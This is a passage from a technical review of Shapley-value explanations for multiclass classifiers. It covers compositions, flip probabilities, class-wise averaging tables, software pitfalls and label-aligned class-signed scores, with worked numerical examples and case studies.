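With the symbols $\oplus$, $\ominus$ and $\odot$ for the first three operations, the Shapley composition of feature $j$ is the usual formula in the new arithmetic:

$$\Phi_j=\bigoplus_{S} w_S\odot\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})\ominus v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the whole list of class probabilities, averaged over the absent features. The result is one list of $K$ parts per feature. For the same instance as before, the calculation gives:

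| Feature | Shapley composition (A, B, C) | Centred logarithms (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=+1$ | (0.434, 0.242, 0.324) | (+0.291, −0.291, 0) |
| $x_2=-1$ | (0.378, 0.403, 0.219) | (+0.162, +0.224, −0.385) |

The baseline is almost exactly one third for each class. Adding the two compositions to it returns the model's prediction, 0.493, 0.293 and 0.213.

Only the ratios between the parts of a composition have a meaning. The part for C in the composition of $x_1$ is 0.324, slightly below a third, but $x_1$ doesn't count against C because the centred logarithm for C, which compares its part with the geometric mean of all three parts, is zero.

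On the probability scale, $x_2$ has no effect on the choice between A and B because it adds 6 points to both. It slightly favours B on the ratio scale, since B is less likely and the same 6 points raise it by a larger proportion.

Noé and colleagues present a proof that only the Shapley composition satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency in this geometry. Efficiency here means that the compositions, combined by multiplying and rescaling, equal the difference between the prediction and the baseline. But dividing that difference equally among all the features would also satisfy these three conditions, so uniqueness needs something like the dummy axiom as well.

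This may seem to conflict with the rigidity theorem, which requires a separate calculation for each class. In fact the two agree. Write $c_k(p)$ for the centred logarithm of part $k$, which for a model's predictions is the centred logit $\tilde z_k$. When two compositions are added, the logarithms of their parts add up, apart from a rescaling term that is the same for every class and cancels when we subtract the mean. So $c_k(a\oplus b)=c_k(a)+c_k(b)$. In the same way, taking a power multiplies $c_k$ by the exponent, and a geometric mean becomes an ordinary average. Applying $c_k$ to the Shapley composition therefore gives

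$$c_k(\Phi_j)=\sum_S w_S\Bigl[\mathbb{E}\,\tilde z_k(x_{S\cup\{j\}},X)-\mathbb{E}\,\tilde z_k(x_S,X)\Bigr]=\phi_j(\tilde z_k),$$

where $X$ supplies the values of the absent features. This is the ordinary Shapley value of one class's centred logit. The calculation never mixes classes, and the parts only appear to depend on each other because rescaling makes them add up to one. (Averaging the probabilities arithmetically before taking logarithms would give slightly different numbers, but still one game per class.)

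Someone who already has logit attributions can thus get Shapley compositions by centring, exponentiating and rescaling them. What the geometry adds is a way of measuring and drawing attributions for all the classes together. Centred logarithms add up to zero, so $K$ of them contain only $K-1$ independent numbers. With three classes, two log-ratio coordinates are enough:

$$u_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B},\qquad u_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}\log\frac{p_A\,p_B}{p_C^2}.$$

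The first coordinate compares A with B, and the second compares both with C. In these coordinates, $x_1$ is the arrow (0.411, 0) and $x_2$ is the arrow (−0.044, 0.472), so the plot makes it easy to see that $x_1$ separates A from B and $x_2$ separates C from the other two.

Noé and colleagues illustrate this with the Iris data, a set of measurements of flowers from three species. An arrow's length, or norm, measures the strength of a feature's effect. The cosine of the angle between two arrows shows whether the features support the same distinction (near 1), opposite sides of it (near −1) or unrelated distinctions (near 0). In the three-class example, the two arrows have lengths of 0.411 and 0.474, and the cosine is −0.09.

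The paper also covers problems with four and ten classes. Four classes need three coordinates, which can still be drawn, but ten classes need nine, too many to draw. The lengths and cosines can still be computed, but a length alone no longer shows which classes a feature separates.

### Probabilities of flipping between classes

*Explaining Multiclass Classifiers with Categorical Values* (Franceschi, Zor and colleagues, 2023) proposed the categorical Shapley value, which gives the probability that a feature flips the outcome from one particular class to another. It shows where the probability a feature adds to a class comes from, which contrasts and compositions do not. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to other kinds of probabilistic output.

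The "outcome" here is a class drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, and not simply the most likely class. The method works as follows:

1. Draw one random number for each class from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail.
2. Without feature $j$, add these numbers to the logits and choose the class with the highest sum. This selects each class with exactly its softmax probability.
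3. Add feature $j$ and choose again with the same random numbers.
4. Record the pair of classes. Over many draws, and averaged over sets $S$ with the Shapley weights, this gives the probability of each flip.

Both draws need to use the same random numbers, because independent draws from a model split evenly between two classes would differ half the time even if the feature had no effect. In practice, a formula replaces the random draws.

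For the instance assigned to A, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Flip | Caused by $x_1=+1$ | Caused by $x_2=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| B to A | 0.075 | 0 |
| C to A | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| B to C | 0.025 | 0 |
| C to B | 0 | 0.055 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.005 |
| Any change | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Subtracting the flips out of a class from the flips into it gives the ordinary attribution. For $x_1$ and class A, this is $0.075+0.025=0.10$. Franceschi and colleagues prove that this always holds, so the flips contain at least as much information as the attributions for the class probabilities.

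Flip probabilities can contain more information than Shapley values. If a feature raises the probability of a class by 1 when it joins first and lowers it by 1 when it joins second, its Shapley value is zero. The flip probabilities record both changes and give the feature the highest possible importance. Contributions cancelling between orders also cause several of the misleading zeros that critics of Shapley values have found.

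Franceschi and colleagues use the probability of any change as an overall importance score, and compare it with absolute pooling for a softmax regression on the Iris data. The two scores ranked the four features differently for about 80% of the training instances, and about a third of those disagreements affected the top feature. They prefer their own score because they argue that the pooled one has no clear interpretation. It does have one for probabilities, since half the pooled total is the net amount of probability that a feature moves between classes. A contrast also gives statements such as "A rather than B" from ordinary Shapley values, although Franceschi and colleagues see no obvious way to get them.

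### The flips depend on a convention

A more serious problem is that the class probabilities don't determine the flips. Consider $x_1$ joining when no other feature is present, which changes the probabilities of A, B and C from one third each to 0.433, 0.233 and 0.333. Gumbel noise is one way of drawing classes with these probabilities. Another is to lay the classes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and choose the class where a single random point falls. Using the same point before and after adding the feature meets the requirement of shared noise, but the answer depends on the order of the classes:

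| Source of shared noise | B to A | B to C | C to A | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel numbers | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.130 |
| One point, classes in order A, B, C | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| One point, classes in order A, C, B | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

All three methods reproduce the model's probabilities exactly and give the same net changes, yet one attributes the whole effect to flips from B to A and another finds no such flips. This example contradicts Franceschi and colleagues' statement that their values don't depend on how the noise enters, as long as the probabilities are correct. They wrongly assume that how often each class occurs before and after determines how often one class turns into another.

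Gumbel noise is still a reasonable convention, because it treats all classes alike and never moves the outcome from one class to another whose probability rises by a smaller proportion. But a flip from B to C doesn't describe anything inside the classifier. Here $x_1$ has no effect on the probability of C, and the flips through C come from the noise. The overall importance score has the same weakness, so some of the disagreement in the Iris comparison may come from the convention.

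### X-rays, photographs and pronouns

Franceschi, Zor and colleagues first applied the method to a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and identifies its subtype, and they presented three example scenarios. The task suits the method because missing a case of pneumonia has different consequences from confusing two subtypes, and separate flip probabilities can show which regions of an image bear on each distinction. The three scenarios illustrate what the explanations look like, but they can't establish how reliable the explanations are.

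The 2024 paper applies the method to photographs. In a picture that a network classified as an Egyptian cat, the ears and tail contributed most to flips from "fox squirrel", a paw to flips from "plastic bag", and parts of the face to flips from a breed of terrier. When the network labelled a confectionery as a shoe shop, it had apparently mistaken bottles in the background for shoes, judging by the flips. A single heatmap for the predicted class couldn't separate these effects.

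Franceschi and colleagues also tested whether flip probabilities identify what separates two classes. They took a handwritten 8 and a photograph of a desktop computer that the network had labelled a monitor, and blacked out parts of each image in order of importance. Ordering the parts by flip probability lowered the probability of one class while raising that of the other. Ordering them by the ordinary attributions for either class generally worked more slowly or changed only one of the two probabilities. But the test covers only two images and omits the most relevant alternative, the contrast. Since a contrast also uses the attributions for both classes, the results don't show that separating the classes requires flip probabilities.

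Another experiment measured gender stereotypes in the language model GPT-2. The feature was the sex of the subject in sentences such as "She works as a", and the classes were about a hundred possible continuations. Averaged over several phrasings, changing the subject from male to female flipped the continuation with probability 0.801. The most common flip was from "pilot" to "nurse", with probability 0.295. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the overall probability of a flip was 0.458, and the most common flip was from "lawyer" to "nurse", with probability 0.072.

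### Measuring only the distance

Some methods measure how far a feature moves the whole set of class probabilities, without singling out any class. Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov (2021), in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions*, discuss two versions. The first replaces each marginal contribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the feature. This standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another is never negative, so it can't distinguish a feature that supports the final prediction from one that opposes it. The resulting scores also don't satisfy efficiency.

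Utkin and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress towards the final prediction. If $P_S$ is the set of class probabilities with the features in $S$, and $P_D$ the one with all the features, the contribution of feature $j$ is

$$D(P_S,P_D)-D(P_{S\cup\{j\}},P_D),$$

where $D$ is a distance. The contribution is positive if the feature brings the probabilities closer to the final prediction and negative if it takes them further away. This is an ordinary Shapley value with minus the distance as the payoff, so it satisfies efficiency: the scores add up to the distance between the baseline and the final prediction.

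A positive score doesn't show which class gained probability or which lost it. If one feature rules out class B and another rules out class C, both can get the same score. A feature can also move probability between two classes without changing the distance from the final prediction, in which case it contributes nothing.

The choice of distance also matters. Utkin and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which adds up the probabilities from the first class to the last and finds the largest gap between the two running totals. This makes sense for ordered classes, such as stages of a disease. For classes without a natural order, the result depends on how someone happened to list them. In the three-class example, the scores for the instance assigned to A are:

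| Order of classes | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| A, C, B | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Listing class C before class B reverses the ranking of the features, although the model is the same. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities would be a safer distance, since it doesn't depend on the order of the classes.

Utkin and colleagues also aim to account for uncertainty when training data are scarce. They replace each set of class probabilities with a range of possible ones and report an interval for every score. Using a single distance keeps these intervals manageable, whereas a full attribution table would need an interval for each combination of feature and class.

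### From one instance to many

These methods differ most in how much a reader has to take in and what survives averaging over a data set:

| Method | Question it answers | Values per feature with ten classes | What an average over instances can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Does the feature favour A over B? | 45 pairs, of which 9 determine the rest | Strength for each pair, after taking absolute values |
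| Shapley composition | How does the feature change the ratios between all the classes? | 10 parts, of which 9 determine the last | Overall strength, from the average length |
| Flip probabilities | Which class does the feature turn into which? | 90 flips | How often each flip occurs, in each direction |
| Distance to the final prediction | Does the feature support the prediction as a whole? | 1 | Average support, without naming any class |

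Like ordinary attributions, signed contrasts tend to cancel when averaged, but averaging their absolute values gives a ranking of the features for each pair of classes. In the three-class example, $x_1$ scores 0.20 and $x_2$ scores 0 for A against B. For either A or B against C, $x_2$ scores 0.18 and $x_1$ scores 0.10.

The subtraction has to come before taking absolute values. Otherwise, the score of $x_1$ for A against B would be $0.10-0.10=0$ instead of 0.20.

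Averaging compositions directly makes them cancel in the same way. Averaging their lengths avoids this, but it is another form of pooling. Averaging the absolute value of each log-ratio coordinate retains more information if the coordinates match distinctions that matter for the task.

Flip probabilities are never negative, so they don't cancel when averaged. Over the data set, $x_1$ flips A to B as often as B to A. The average shows that $x_1$ separates the two classes, but not which of its values favours which class. The number of flips is a bigger obstacle. For their photographs, Franceschi and colleagues merged all but the 25 most likely classes into one, which still left 650 possible flips for each patch. Those 25 classes vary between photographs, so the results can't simply be averaged.

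For most classifiers, contrasts are the most practical choice. They work with any existing attribution table, their meaning doesn't depend on a noise convention, and a reader can restrict them to the few pairs that matter, such as the true class and the class wrongly predicted instead. Compositions are worth the extra effort when the question is about ratios among a few classes. Flip probabilities are worth it when a feature's contributions cancel between orders, which would otherwise hide its influence.

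## Choosing the class output and the instances to average

"The most important features for class A" can mean two things. If the class is an output, we average the attributions for A's probability over some set of instances. If it is a group of instances, we average over the members of A. A class-wise summary requires choosing both an output and a set of instances, and the two choices are easy to confuse. The documentation for shapviz, an R package for plotting Shapley values, has two examples that give importance scores for the three species of Iris flowers. In one, a classifier has an output for each species, and the package keeps a separate matrix of attributions for each output. In the other, the model predicts sepal length, so it has only one output, and the package groups the flowers by species afterwards.

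### A K by K table for each feature

With $K$ class outputs and the $K$ classes as instance groups, each feature has $K^2$ averages. If $G_c$ contains the $n_c$ instances of class $c$, the average for output $k$ is

$$T_j(k,c)=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in G_c}\phi_{jk}^{(i)}.$$

To fill in this table for the three-class example, we need to know which class each instance really belongs to. Suppose the model's probabilities are correct, so that an instance with $p_A=0.493$ belongs to A 49.3% of the time. Each class then makes up a third of the data, and 65% of the members of A have $x_1=+1$. The average of $x_1$ over A is therefore $0.65-0.35=0.30$, and its average attribution for output A is $0.10\times0.30=0.03$. The other entries follow in the same way:

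| Class output | $x_1$, true A | $x_1$, true B | $x_1$, true C | $x_2$, true A | $x_2$, true B | $x_2$, true C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.0108 | 0.0108 | −0.0216 |
| B | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0108 | 0.0108 | −0.0216 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0216 | −0.0216 | 0.0432 |

Most class-wise summaries use only the diagonal, where the output and the group are the same class. For A, the diagonal values are 0.03 for $x_1$ and 0.0108 for $x_2$, so both features raise the probability of A on average among its own members. The rest of the column shows how the other classes' probabilities change. For members of A, $x_1$ shifts probability from B to A, whereas $x_2$ raises A and B equally and lowers C. Subtracting row B from row A gives the average contrast between the two classes, which for members of A is 0.06 for $x_1$ and zero for $x_2$.

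The zeros for $x_1$ have two causes. $x_1$ has no effect on output C, so that whole row is zero. It does affect output A, but members of C have $x_1=+1$ and $x_1=-1$ equally often, so attributions of +0.10 and −0.10 cancel. Averaging absolute values distinguishes the two cases, giving 0 for output C and 0.10 for output A, so computing both versions of the table is worthwhile.

The signed averages also exaggerate differences between features. In an additive model with independent features and correct probabilities, a diagonal entry equals the mean squared attribution divided by the class's share of the data. For $x_1$ and A, the entry is $0.10^2/(1/3)=0.03$. The attributions of $x_1$ for A are 1.67 times as large as those of $x_2$, but the diagonal entry of $x_1$ is 2.78 times as large. Under these conditions a diagonal entry can't be negative, so a clearly negative one in a real model suggests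 poor calibration, interactions or dependent features.

### Why averages over all instances cancel

Each column adds up to zero because the class probabilities always sum to one. Each row also adds up to zero. The classes in the example are equally common, so the mean of a row is the average attribution over all instances, which is zero.

The cancellation is easiest to see in an additive model with independent features, when the background data are the same data that we average over. A feature's attribution is then its contribution to the output minus its average contribution, so its attributions average to zero. Exact Shapley values cancel even without additivity or independence, but the background data must still match the data we average over. Conditional Shapley values cancel in any model because averaging a conditional expectation over the values it is conditioned on gives the overall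 average, so every $v(S)$ averages to the baseline.

Marginal Shapley values cancel in any model too, but the proof takes another step. Let $m(S)$ be the average of $v(S)$ over the data. Computing it means taking the features in $S$ from one random instance and the remaining features from another. Swapping the two instances makes no difference on average, so

$$m(S)=m(\bar S).$$

If the features in $S$ arrive before feature $j$ and the remaining features, $R$, arrive after it, the average contribution of $j$ is $m(S\cup\{j\})-m(S)$. In the reverse order, $j$ arrives after the features in $R$ and contributes $m(R\cup\{j\})-m(R)$, which equals $m(S)-m(S\cup\{j\})$. Since every order has a reverse, the contributions cancel in pairs.

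The cancellation can fail when the background data differ from the data being averaged. If the background for the three-class example contains only instances with $x_1=+1$, the attribution of $x_1$ for A is 0 when $x_1=+1$ and −0.20 when $x_1=-1$. The average over all four instances is then −0.10, which reflects the choice of background and not a general tendency of $x_1$ to count against A.

The other is that the software approximates $v(S)$. Without background data, the tree algorithm in SHAP follows each tree's branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went down each. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if $u$ and $w$ are both "yes" and 0 otherwise, and checks $w$ only if $u$ is "yes". In the training data, both are "yes" for 40% of instances, both are "no" for 40%, only $u$ is "yes" for 10%, and only $w$ is "yes" for 10%. The algorithm's attributions then average +0.075 for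 $u$ and −0.075 for $w$, although the output depends on both features in the same way. With this algorithm, a zero average for every feature does require an additive model or independent features.

A signed average over all instances is therefore zero unless one of these mismatches is present. To keep the signs, one has to average over a narrower group of instances.

### Choosing the instance group

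The usual choices are all instances, those whose true class is A, those whose predicted class is A, and those for which both are A. These are the averages for output A in the example:

| Instance group | Average for $x_1$ | Average for $x_2$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All instances | 0 (absolute 0.10) | 0 (absolute 0.06) | How much does the feature move the probability of A, in either direction? |
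| True class A | 0.030 | 0.011 | Does the feature help the model to recognise members of A? |
| Predicted class A | 0.100 | 0.060 | What supports A when the model chooses it? |
| Correctly classified as A | 0.100 | 0.060 | What supports A when the model chooses it and is right? |

The averages over the true class are much smaller because the model misclassifies 63% of the members of A. Over those misclassified members, the averages are −0.011 for $x_1$ and −0.018 for $x_2$, so both features slightly lower the output for A on average. A low score for a true class can mean that a feature has little effect, or that it helps with some members and hurts with others. Comparing the correctly classified members with the misclassified ones distinguishes these two cases.

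Grouping by predicted class includes instances that the model wrongly assigned to the class. In the example, 50.7% of the instances assigned to A belong to B or C. They don't change the averages, because all the instances assigned to A have the same two feature values. In a larger model they usually would, since the model may assign them to A for different reasons than it does A's true members. Including them makes it harder to learn what A looks like but helps in auditing all the model's decisions, right or wrong.

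Averages over the predicted class are also biased towards positive scores. The model assigns an instance to A when A's probability is high, so by efficiency the attributions for A usually have a positive total, even if the classifier was trained on random labels. Averages over the true class don't have this bias if the instances come from held-out data. For a classifier trained on random labels, they would be close to zero because its outputs would be unrelated to the true classes. The true labels only group the instances, though, and don't affect their attributions.

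Correctly classified instances show most clearly what a successful prediction relies on. But the group can be tiny for a class that the model seldom recognises, such as dementia with Lewy bodies in the protein study by Xu and colleagues, and a few easy cases would then represent the whole class. The group of instances predicted as the class can even be empty if another class always has a higher probability. For new data without labels, however, the only options are to average over all instances or over those predicted as the class.

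### X-ray sources grouped by prediction

Kumaran, Mandal and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Explainable machine learning classification of Chandra X-ray sources*, grouped objects by predicted class. Kumaran and others had earlier trained an eight-class classifier on 7,703 labelled objects and applied it to 277,069 sources detected by the Chandra X-ray Observatory. To explain the three largest classes (active galactic nuclei, stars, and young stellar objects), Kumaran, Mandal and Bhattacharyya trained a new one-vs-rest classifier for each. They trained each one on all the labelled members of its class and an equal number of other objects.

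Kumaran and colleagues explained the one-vs-rest log-odds for each class and averaged over every source with a probability above 0.5. They averaged the signed attributions because they wanted features that add to a positive prediction, then divided by the largest average in the class. The top feature in each class therefore always scores 1.00, so the scores can't be compared between classes. The top feature was the infrared brightness W1 for galactic nuclei, the colour J−W1 (the difference in brightness between the J and W1 wavelength bands) for stars, and the colour J−H for young stellar objects.

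Signed averages can hide a feature's effect even within a well-chosen group. For example, the measure of medium-energy X-rays supports "star" below about 14.8 and counts against it above that value. Among the sources classified as stars, its positive and negative attributions nearly cancel, so its score is close to zero and it isn't among the ten features listed for stars. Averaging absolute values over the same sources would have kept its effect visible. Kumaran and colleagues estimated the averages from smoothed histograms because most of the distributions weren't normal, but smoothing doesn't stop positive and negative values from cancelling. They did find the effect by plotting the feature's attributions against its values.

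The threshold of 0.5 works for these separate classifiers, but it can put one source into two groups or none. It would be a poor choice for a single classifier with many classes. In the three-class example, the highest probability is 0.493, so every group would be empty. Assigning each instance to its most likely class avoids this problem.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the new classifiers remain consistent with the original one. For one galactic nucleus, the probabilities are close, at 0.993 and 0.997. But the new classifiers don't use the sources' positions in the Galaxy and were trained on balanced samples, so their attributions may not match those of the original model, which produced the catalogue. The scores also cover only the diagonal of the table. Among sources where the original model's top two probabilities were nearly equal, the most common confusion was between galactic nuclei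 and stars. Averaging the attributions for "star" over the galactic nuclei could help explain this confusion.

### Biological networks grouped by true class

In *Transformation of Biological Networks into Images via Semantic Cartography for Visual Interpretation*, Mostafa, Xing and Islam (2025) averaged Shapley values over the test samples in each class. Their method turns every node of a network, such as a cell or a gene, into a small image and classifies the image with a neural network. They explained the softmax probability of each class, used the full data set as background, and kept the signs of the Shapley values when averaging.

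In an atlas of mouse cells with 55 cell types, the model was 97.4% accurate, so few misclassified cells could distort the averages overall. The gene Alb was a strong and exclusive predictor of liver cells. Activity of the gene Epcam supported epithelial cells, while its inactivity helped identify cells such as fibroblasts. A positive average attribution therefore doesn't mean the feature has a high value in that class, since a low value can also support a class. Showing the average feature value next to the average attribution would make this clear.

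Errors matter more in another of their tasks, which assigns genes to 54 human tissues. Accuracy was 83.2%, but the average F1 over the tissues was only 65.3%, which suggests that the model did much worse on some of the smaller classes. The average attributions for those classes mix correctly classified genes with many misclassified ones. Mostafa and colleagues could have averaged the two groups separately without computing new attributions.

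They report that the most important feature for a tissue was usually the gene's activity in that tissue. This is reassuring but not a biological discovery, because they defined each gene's class as the tissue where it is most active and gave the model the gene's activity in all 54 tissues. Because the answer is known, the task is a useful test of whether the class-wise averages pick out the right features.

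### From a fitted model to a class-wise table

The procedure is short once the model can produce all $K$ outputs:

1. Choose the class output and the background data. Save the model's outputs for the instances to explain, on the same scale as the attributions.
2. Compute the attributions and arrange them by instance, feature and class, in that order.
3. For every instance and class, check that the baseline plus the attributions equals the output. For probabilities, also check that each feature's attributions sum to zero over the classes.
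4. Choose the instance groups, and note how many instances and errors each contains. Averages over small groups have a large sampling error.
5. Average over the instances only, once with signs and once with absolute values.
6. Rank the features separately for each class.

In Python, the check and the signed averages take three lines. Here `phi` holds the attributions for `n` instances and `d` features, `base` the `K` baselines, `out` the model's outputs, and `y` the true classes, numbered from 0:

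```python
assert phi.shape == (n, d, K)
assert np.allclose(base + phi.sum(axis=1), out, atol=1e-4)
T = np.stack([phi[y == c].mean(axis=0) for c in range(K)], axis=2)
```

`T[j]` is the $K$ by $K$ table for feature `j`, with class outputs as rows and instance groups as columns. Replacing `y` with `out.argmax(axis=1)` groups the instances by predicted class instead.

Kumaran and colleagues' numbers for one galactic nucleus illustrate the check. The baseline of 0.083 and the total attribution of 4.83 add up to 4.913, which matches the reported output of 4.92 apart from rounding.

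The check detects a wrong scale, a missing feature or rows in a different order. It misses class names in the wrong order and swapped feature names, which don't change the total. A linear model allows a stricter test because a formula gives its exact attributions. Seldon's *Kernel SHAP explanation for multinomial logistic regression models* compares these with estimated attributions. For one of three types of wine, the estimated and exact attributions ranked the features similarly, except that alcohol and flavanoids swapped places. Running the same code on a simple softmax regression first, with logits as the outputs, can reveal mistakes that checking the totals doesn't.

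### Software pitfalls

Many mistakes come from the order of the array axes. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.45.0 changed the format for models with several outputs in March 2024. Attributions from XGBoost, a package for boosted trees, use yet another order when a user requests them directly:

| Source of attributions | Format for a multi-class model |
|---|---|
| SHAP before 0.45.0 | A list with one array per class, each ordered by instance and feature |
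| SHAP from 0.45.0 | One array ordered by instance, feature and class |
| XGBoost | One array ordered by instance, class and feature, with an extra column at the end |

The extra column holds the baseline. *ShapValues* describes the same convention for CatBoost, another boosting package. Anyone who forgets to remove that column may rank the baseline as a feature.

Old code can still run on the new format but give wrong results. In Python, `shap_values[1]` used to select the second class, but it now selects the second instance. The line `np.abs(shap_values).mean(axis=0)` used to average over the classes, which is absolute pooling for each instance, but it now averages over the instances. If the number of features equals the number of classes, the result has the expected number of columns, so the mistake shows only in the number of rows.

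An error message is a better outcome. After the change, users of the package explainerdashboard (2024) reported the error *shap_values should be 2d, instead shape=(200, 21, 2)!*, and the developers released a fix within days.

Averaging over the wrong axis is often visible in the results. Averaging signed attributions for probabilities over the classes gives zeros, or rounding errors such as $10^{-17}$. Averaging over the features removes all information about individual features and gives one number per instance and class, equal to the output minus the baseline, divided by the number of features.

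For boosted trees, SHAP explains the raw output by default, so the baseline plus the attributions equals a logit, not the probability the model reports. With three or more classes, converting these sums to probabilities requires applying softmax to all $K$ together. SHAP's built-in check of the totals covers only raw outputs, so explanations of probabilities need a separate check. The check on raw outputs is worth repeating too, because a May 2026 release fixed an error in the multi-class totals that SHAP computed on GPUs.

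Plots can also hide the choice of class. ATOM's *plot_shap_beeswarm* and *plot_shap_bar* each show a single class, and the beeswarm plot shows class 1 by default. Someone with a three-class model could easily mistake that plot for a summary of the whole model. SHAP's bar plot instead shows all the classes in stacked bars. It can also draw separate bars for several groups of instances, but those bars form a row of the $K$ by $K$ table only if the user first selects one class output.

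An April 2024 report in SHAP's *Issues* describes an interaction plot that appeared in place of a multi-class summary plot. The new format probably caused the error, since interaction values for a single output also form a three-dimensional array. Version 0.47.0 fixed the multi-class summary plot in March 2025, so figures made with versions between the format change and this fix are worth checking.

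To produce a combined ranking, the ranking function in Alibi, Seldon's library, takes the absolute values of the Shapley values and then sums them over all the outputs. Its documentation incorrectly describes the reverse order, which would give zero for probabilities.

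## Summaries tied to the labels and to the loss

A feature can have a large mean absolute attribution for a class without helping the model to recognise that class, because the mean counts every change in the class's output, including increases for instances of other classes. For example, a feature $w$ could be added to the three-class example that is +1 or −1 equally often and is unrelated to the other features and the true class. If the model has wrongly learned to add $0.15w$ to $p_A$ and subtract it from $p_B$, the mean absolute attribution of $w$ for A is 0.15, compared with 0.10 for $x_1$ and 0.06 for $x_2$, so the useless feature ranks first.

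Hué, Hurlin and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*, found a milder mismatch in a model that predicts which borrowers will default on car loans. They used Shapley values to divide the model's AUC, instead of its output, among ten features. The AUC on test data was 0.752, an improvement of 0.252 over chance. The amount borrowed accounted for about 40% of this improvement but only 28% of the total mean absolute attribution. The car price's share of the attribution was more than twice its share of the improvement. The model has only two classes, so pooling across classes can't explain the difference.

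A summary is aligned with the classification task if it rewards attributions that raise a class's output for its members and lower it for other instances, and penalises attributions that do the opposite. Computing such a summary requires the true labels, which the mean absolute attribution doesn't use.

### The class-signed Shapley value

The simplest aligned score comes from Cano Achuri, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable EEG biomarkers for neurological disease models in mice using bag-of-waves classifiers*. Let $s_k$ be +1 for members of class $k$ and −1 for all other instances. The average class-signed Shapley value of feature $j$ is

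$$\sigma_{jk}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[s_k\,\phi_{jk}\bigr].$$

In the three-class example, an instance belongs to A with the original probability $p_A$, without the $w$ term, so $s_A$ averages $2p_A-1$ for instances of its kind. The attribution of $x_1$ for A is $0.10x_1$. When we multiply the two and average over the data, only the $x_1$ term in $p_A$ survives, which gives $2\times0.10\times0.10=0.02$. The other values follow in the same way:

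| Class output | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.0288 | 0 |

The useless feature now gets zero for every class, because its attributions are positive as often as negative among the members of each.

The class-signed value equals the covariance between $\phi_{jk}$ and $s_k$ plus a second term, the average attribution times $2\pi_k-1$, where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of the class. The second term is zero if the attributions average zero over the data. In the earlier case where every background instance has $x_1=+1$, the average attribution of $x_1$ for A is −0.10, so its class-signed value rises from 0.02 to 0.053 although the model is the same. Computing the covariance directly leaves out the second term.

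When the attributions average zero, the class-signed value is also $2\pi_k$ times the average attribution over the true members of the class, so both rank the features for a single class in the same order. The factor $2\pi_k$ makes the values small for rare classes, so they aren't comparable between classes. Dividing the class-signed value by $2\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$ gives the average attribution among members minus the average among non-members. For $x_1$ and class A, this difference is $0.03-(-0.015)=0.045$.

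In a linear model, the class-signed value is the feature's coefficient times the covariance between the feature and $s_k$. A positive score, like an average over the true class, doesn't show whether high or low values of the feature support the class. A negative score means the model uses the feature in the wrong direction on these data.

However, the score doesn't penalise attributions that are too large. Doubling a feature's attributions doubles its class-signed value, even if they were already the right size and doubling them makes the model overconfident.

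### A relative in random forests

The standard importance score for random forests is also tied to the labels. It adds up how much each split on a feature reduces the impurity, or mixture of labels, in a tree. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved that for a single tree this score equals the covariance between the label and the feature's contribution to the prediction. This contribution is the total change in the average label at the splits on that feature along an instance's path through the tree, which is not a Shapley value.

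*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) points out that, with labels of 0 and 1, the formula sums the contributions only over instances with label 1. For several classes, *Interpreting Deep Forest through Feature Contribution and MDI Feature Importance* (2023) sums the variance of the labels over the classes. The usual importance score is therefore tied to the labels but pooled across classes. Keeping the covariances separate by class would give a score for each class.

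The forest score is known to overrate irrelevant features when it is computed on training data, and class-signed values can do the same. A deep tree fits noise in its training data, so even an irrelevant feature's contributions agree with the training labels. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* gives the example of a misleadingly high score for a passenger's ID number. Li and colleagues solved the problem by scoring each tree on the instances left out of its training sample. In their tests, this often separated relevant features from noise with an AUC 5–10% higher than other importance measures. Class-signed values also need held-out data.

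### Brain recordings from 45 mice

Cano Achuri and colleagues used the class-signed value to look for signs of a genetic disorder in EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Their 45 mice came from three strains. Some mice in each strain lacked one copy of the gene *TSC1*, a defect associated with epilepsy, so there were six groups. The researchers learned 200 typical one-second waveforms from each group and counted how often each of the 1,200 waveforms best matched a two-second window of a recording. They weighted and rescaled these counts, then used them as features in logistic regression models.

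They define the output they explain as the one-vs-rest log-odds, but calculate a feature's attribution as its coefficient times its value minus the average, $\beta_{jk}(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$. This formula is exact with two classes, but with three or more, the one-vs-rest log-odds aren't linear in the features, so it gives the attribution for the logit instead.

The mismatch matters little here. The waveforms that Cano Achuri and colleagues report come from two-class models, which distinguish mice with the defect from mice of the same strain without it. Even in their multi-class models, the logits are less arbitrary than usual. Training penalises the sum of squared coefficients, and subtracting each feature's mean coefficient over the classes lowers this penalty without changing any prediction. Each feature's fitted coefficients therefore sum to zero over the classes, so its attributions equal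 those for the centred logits.

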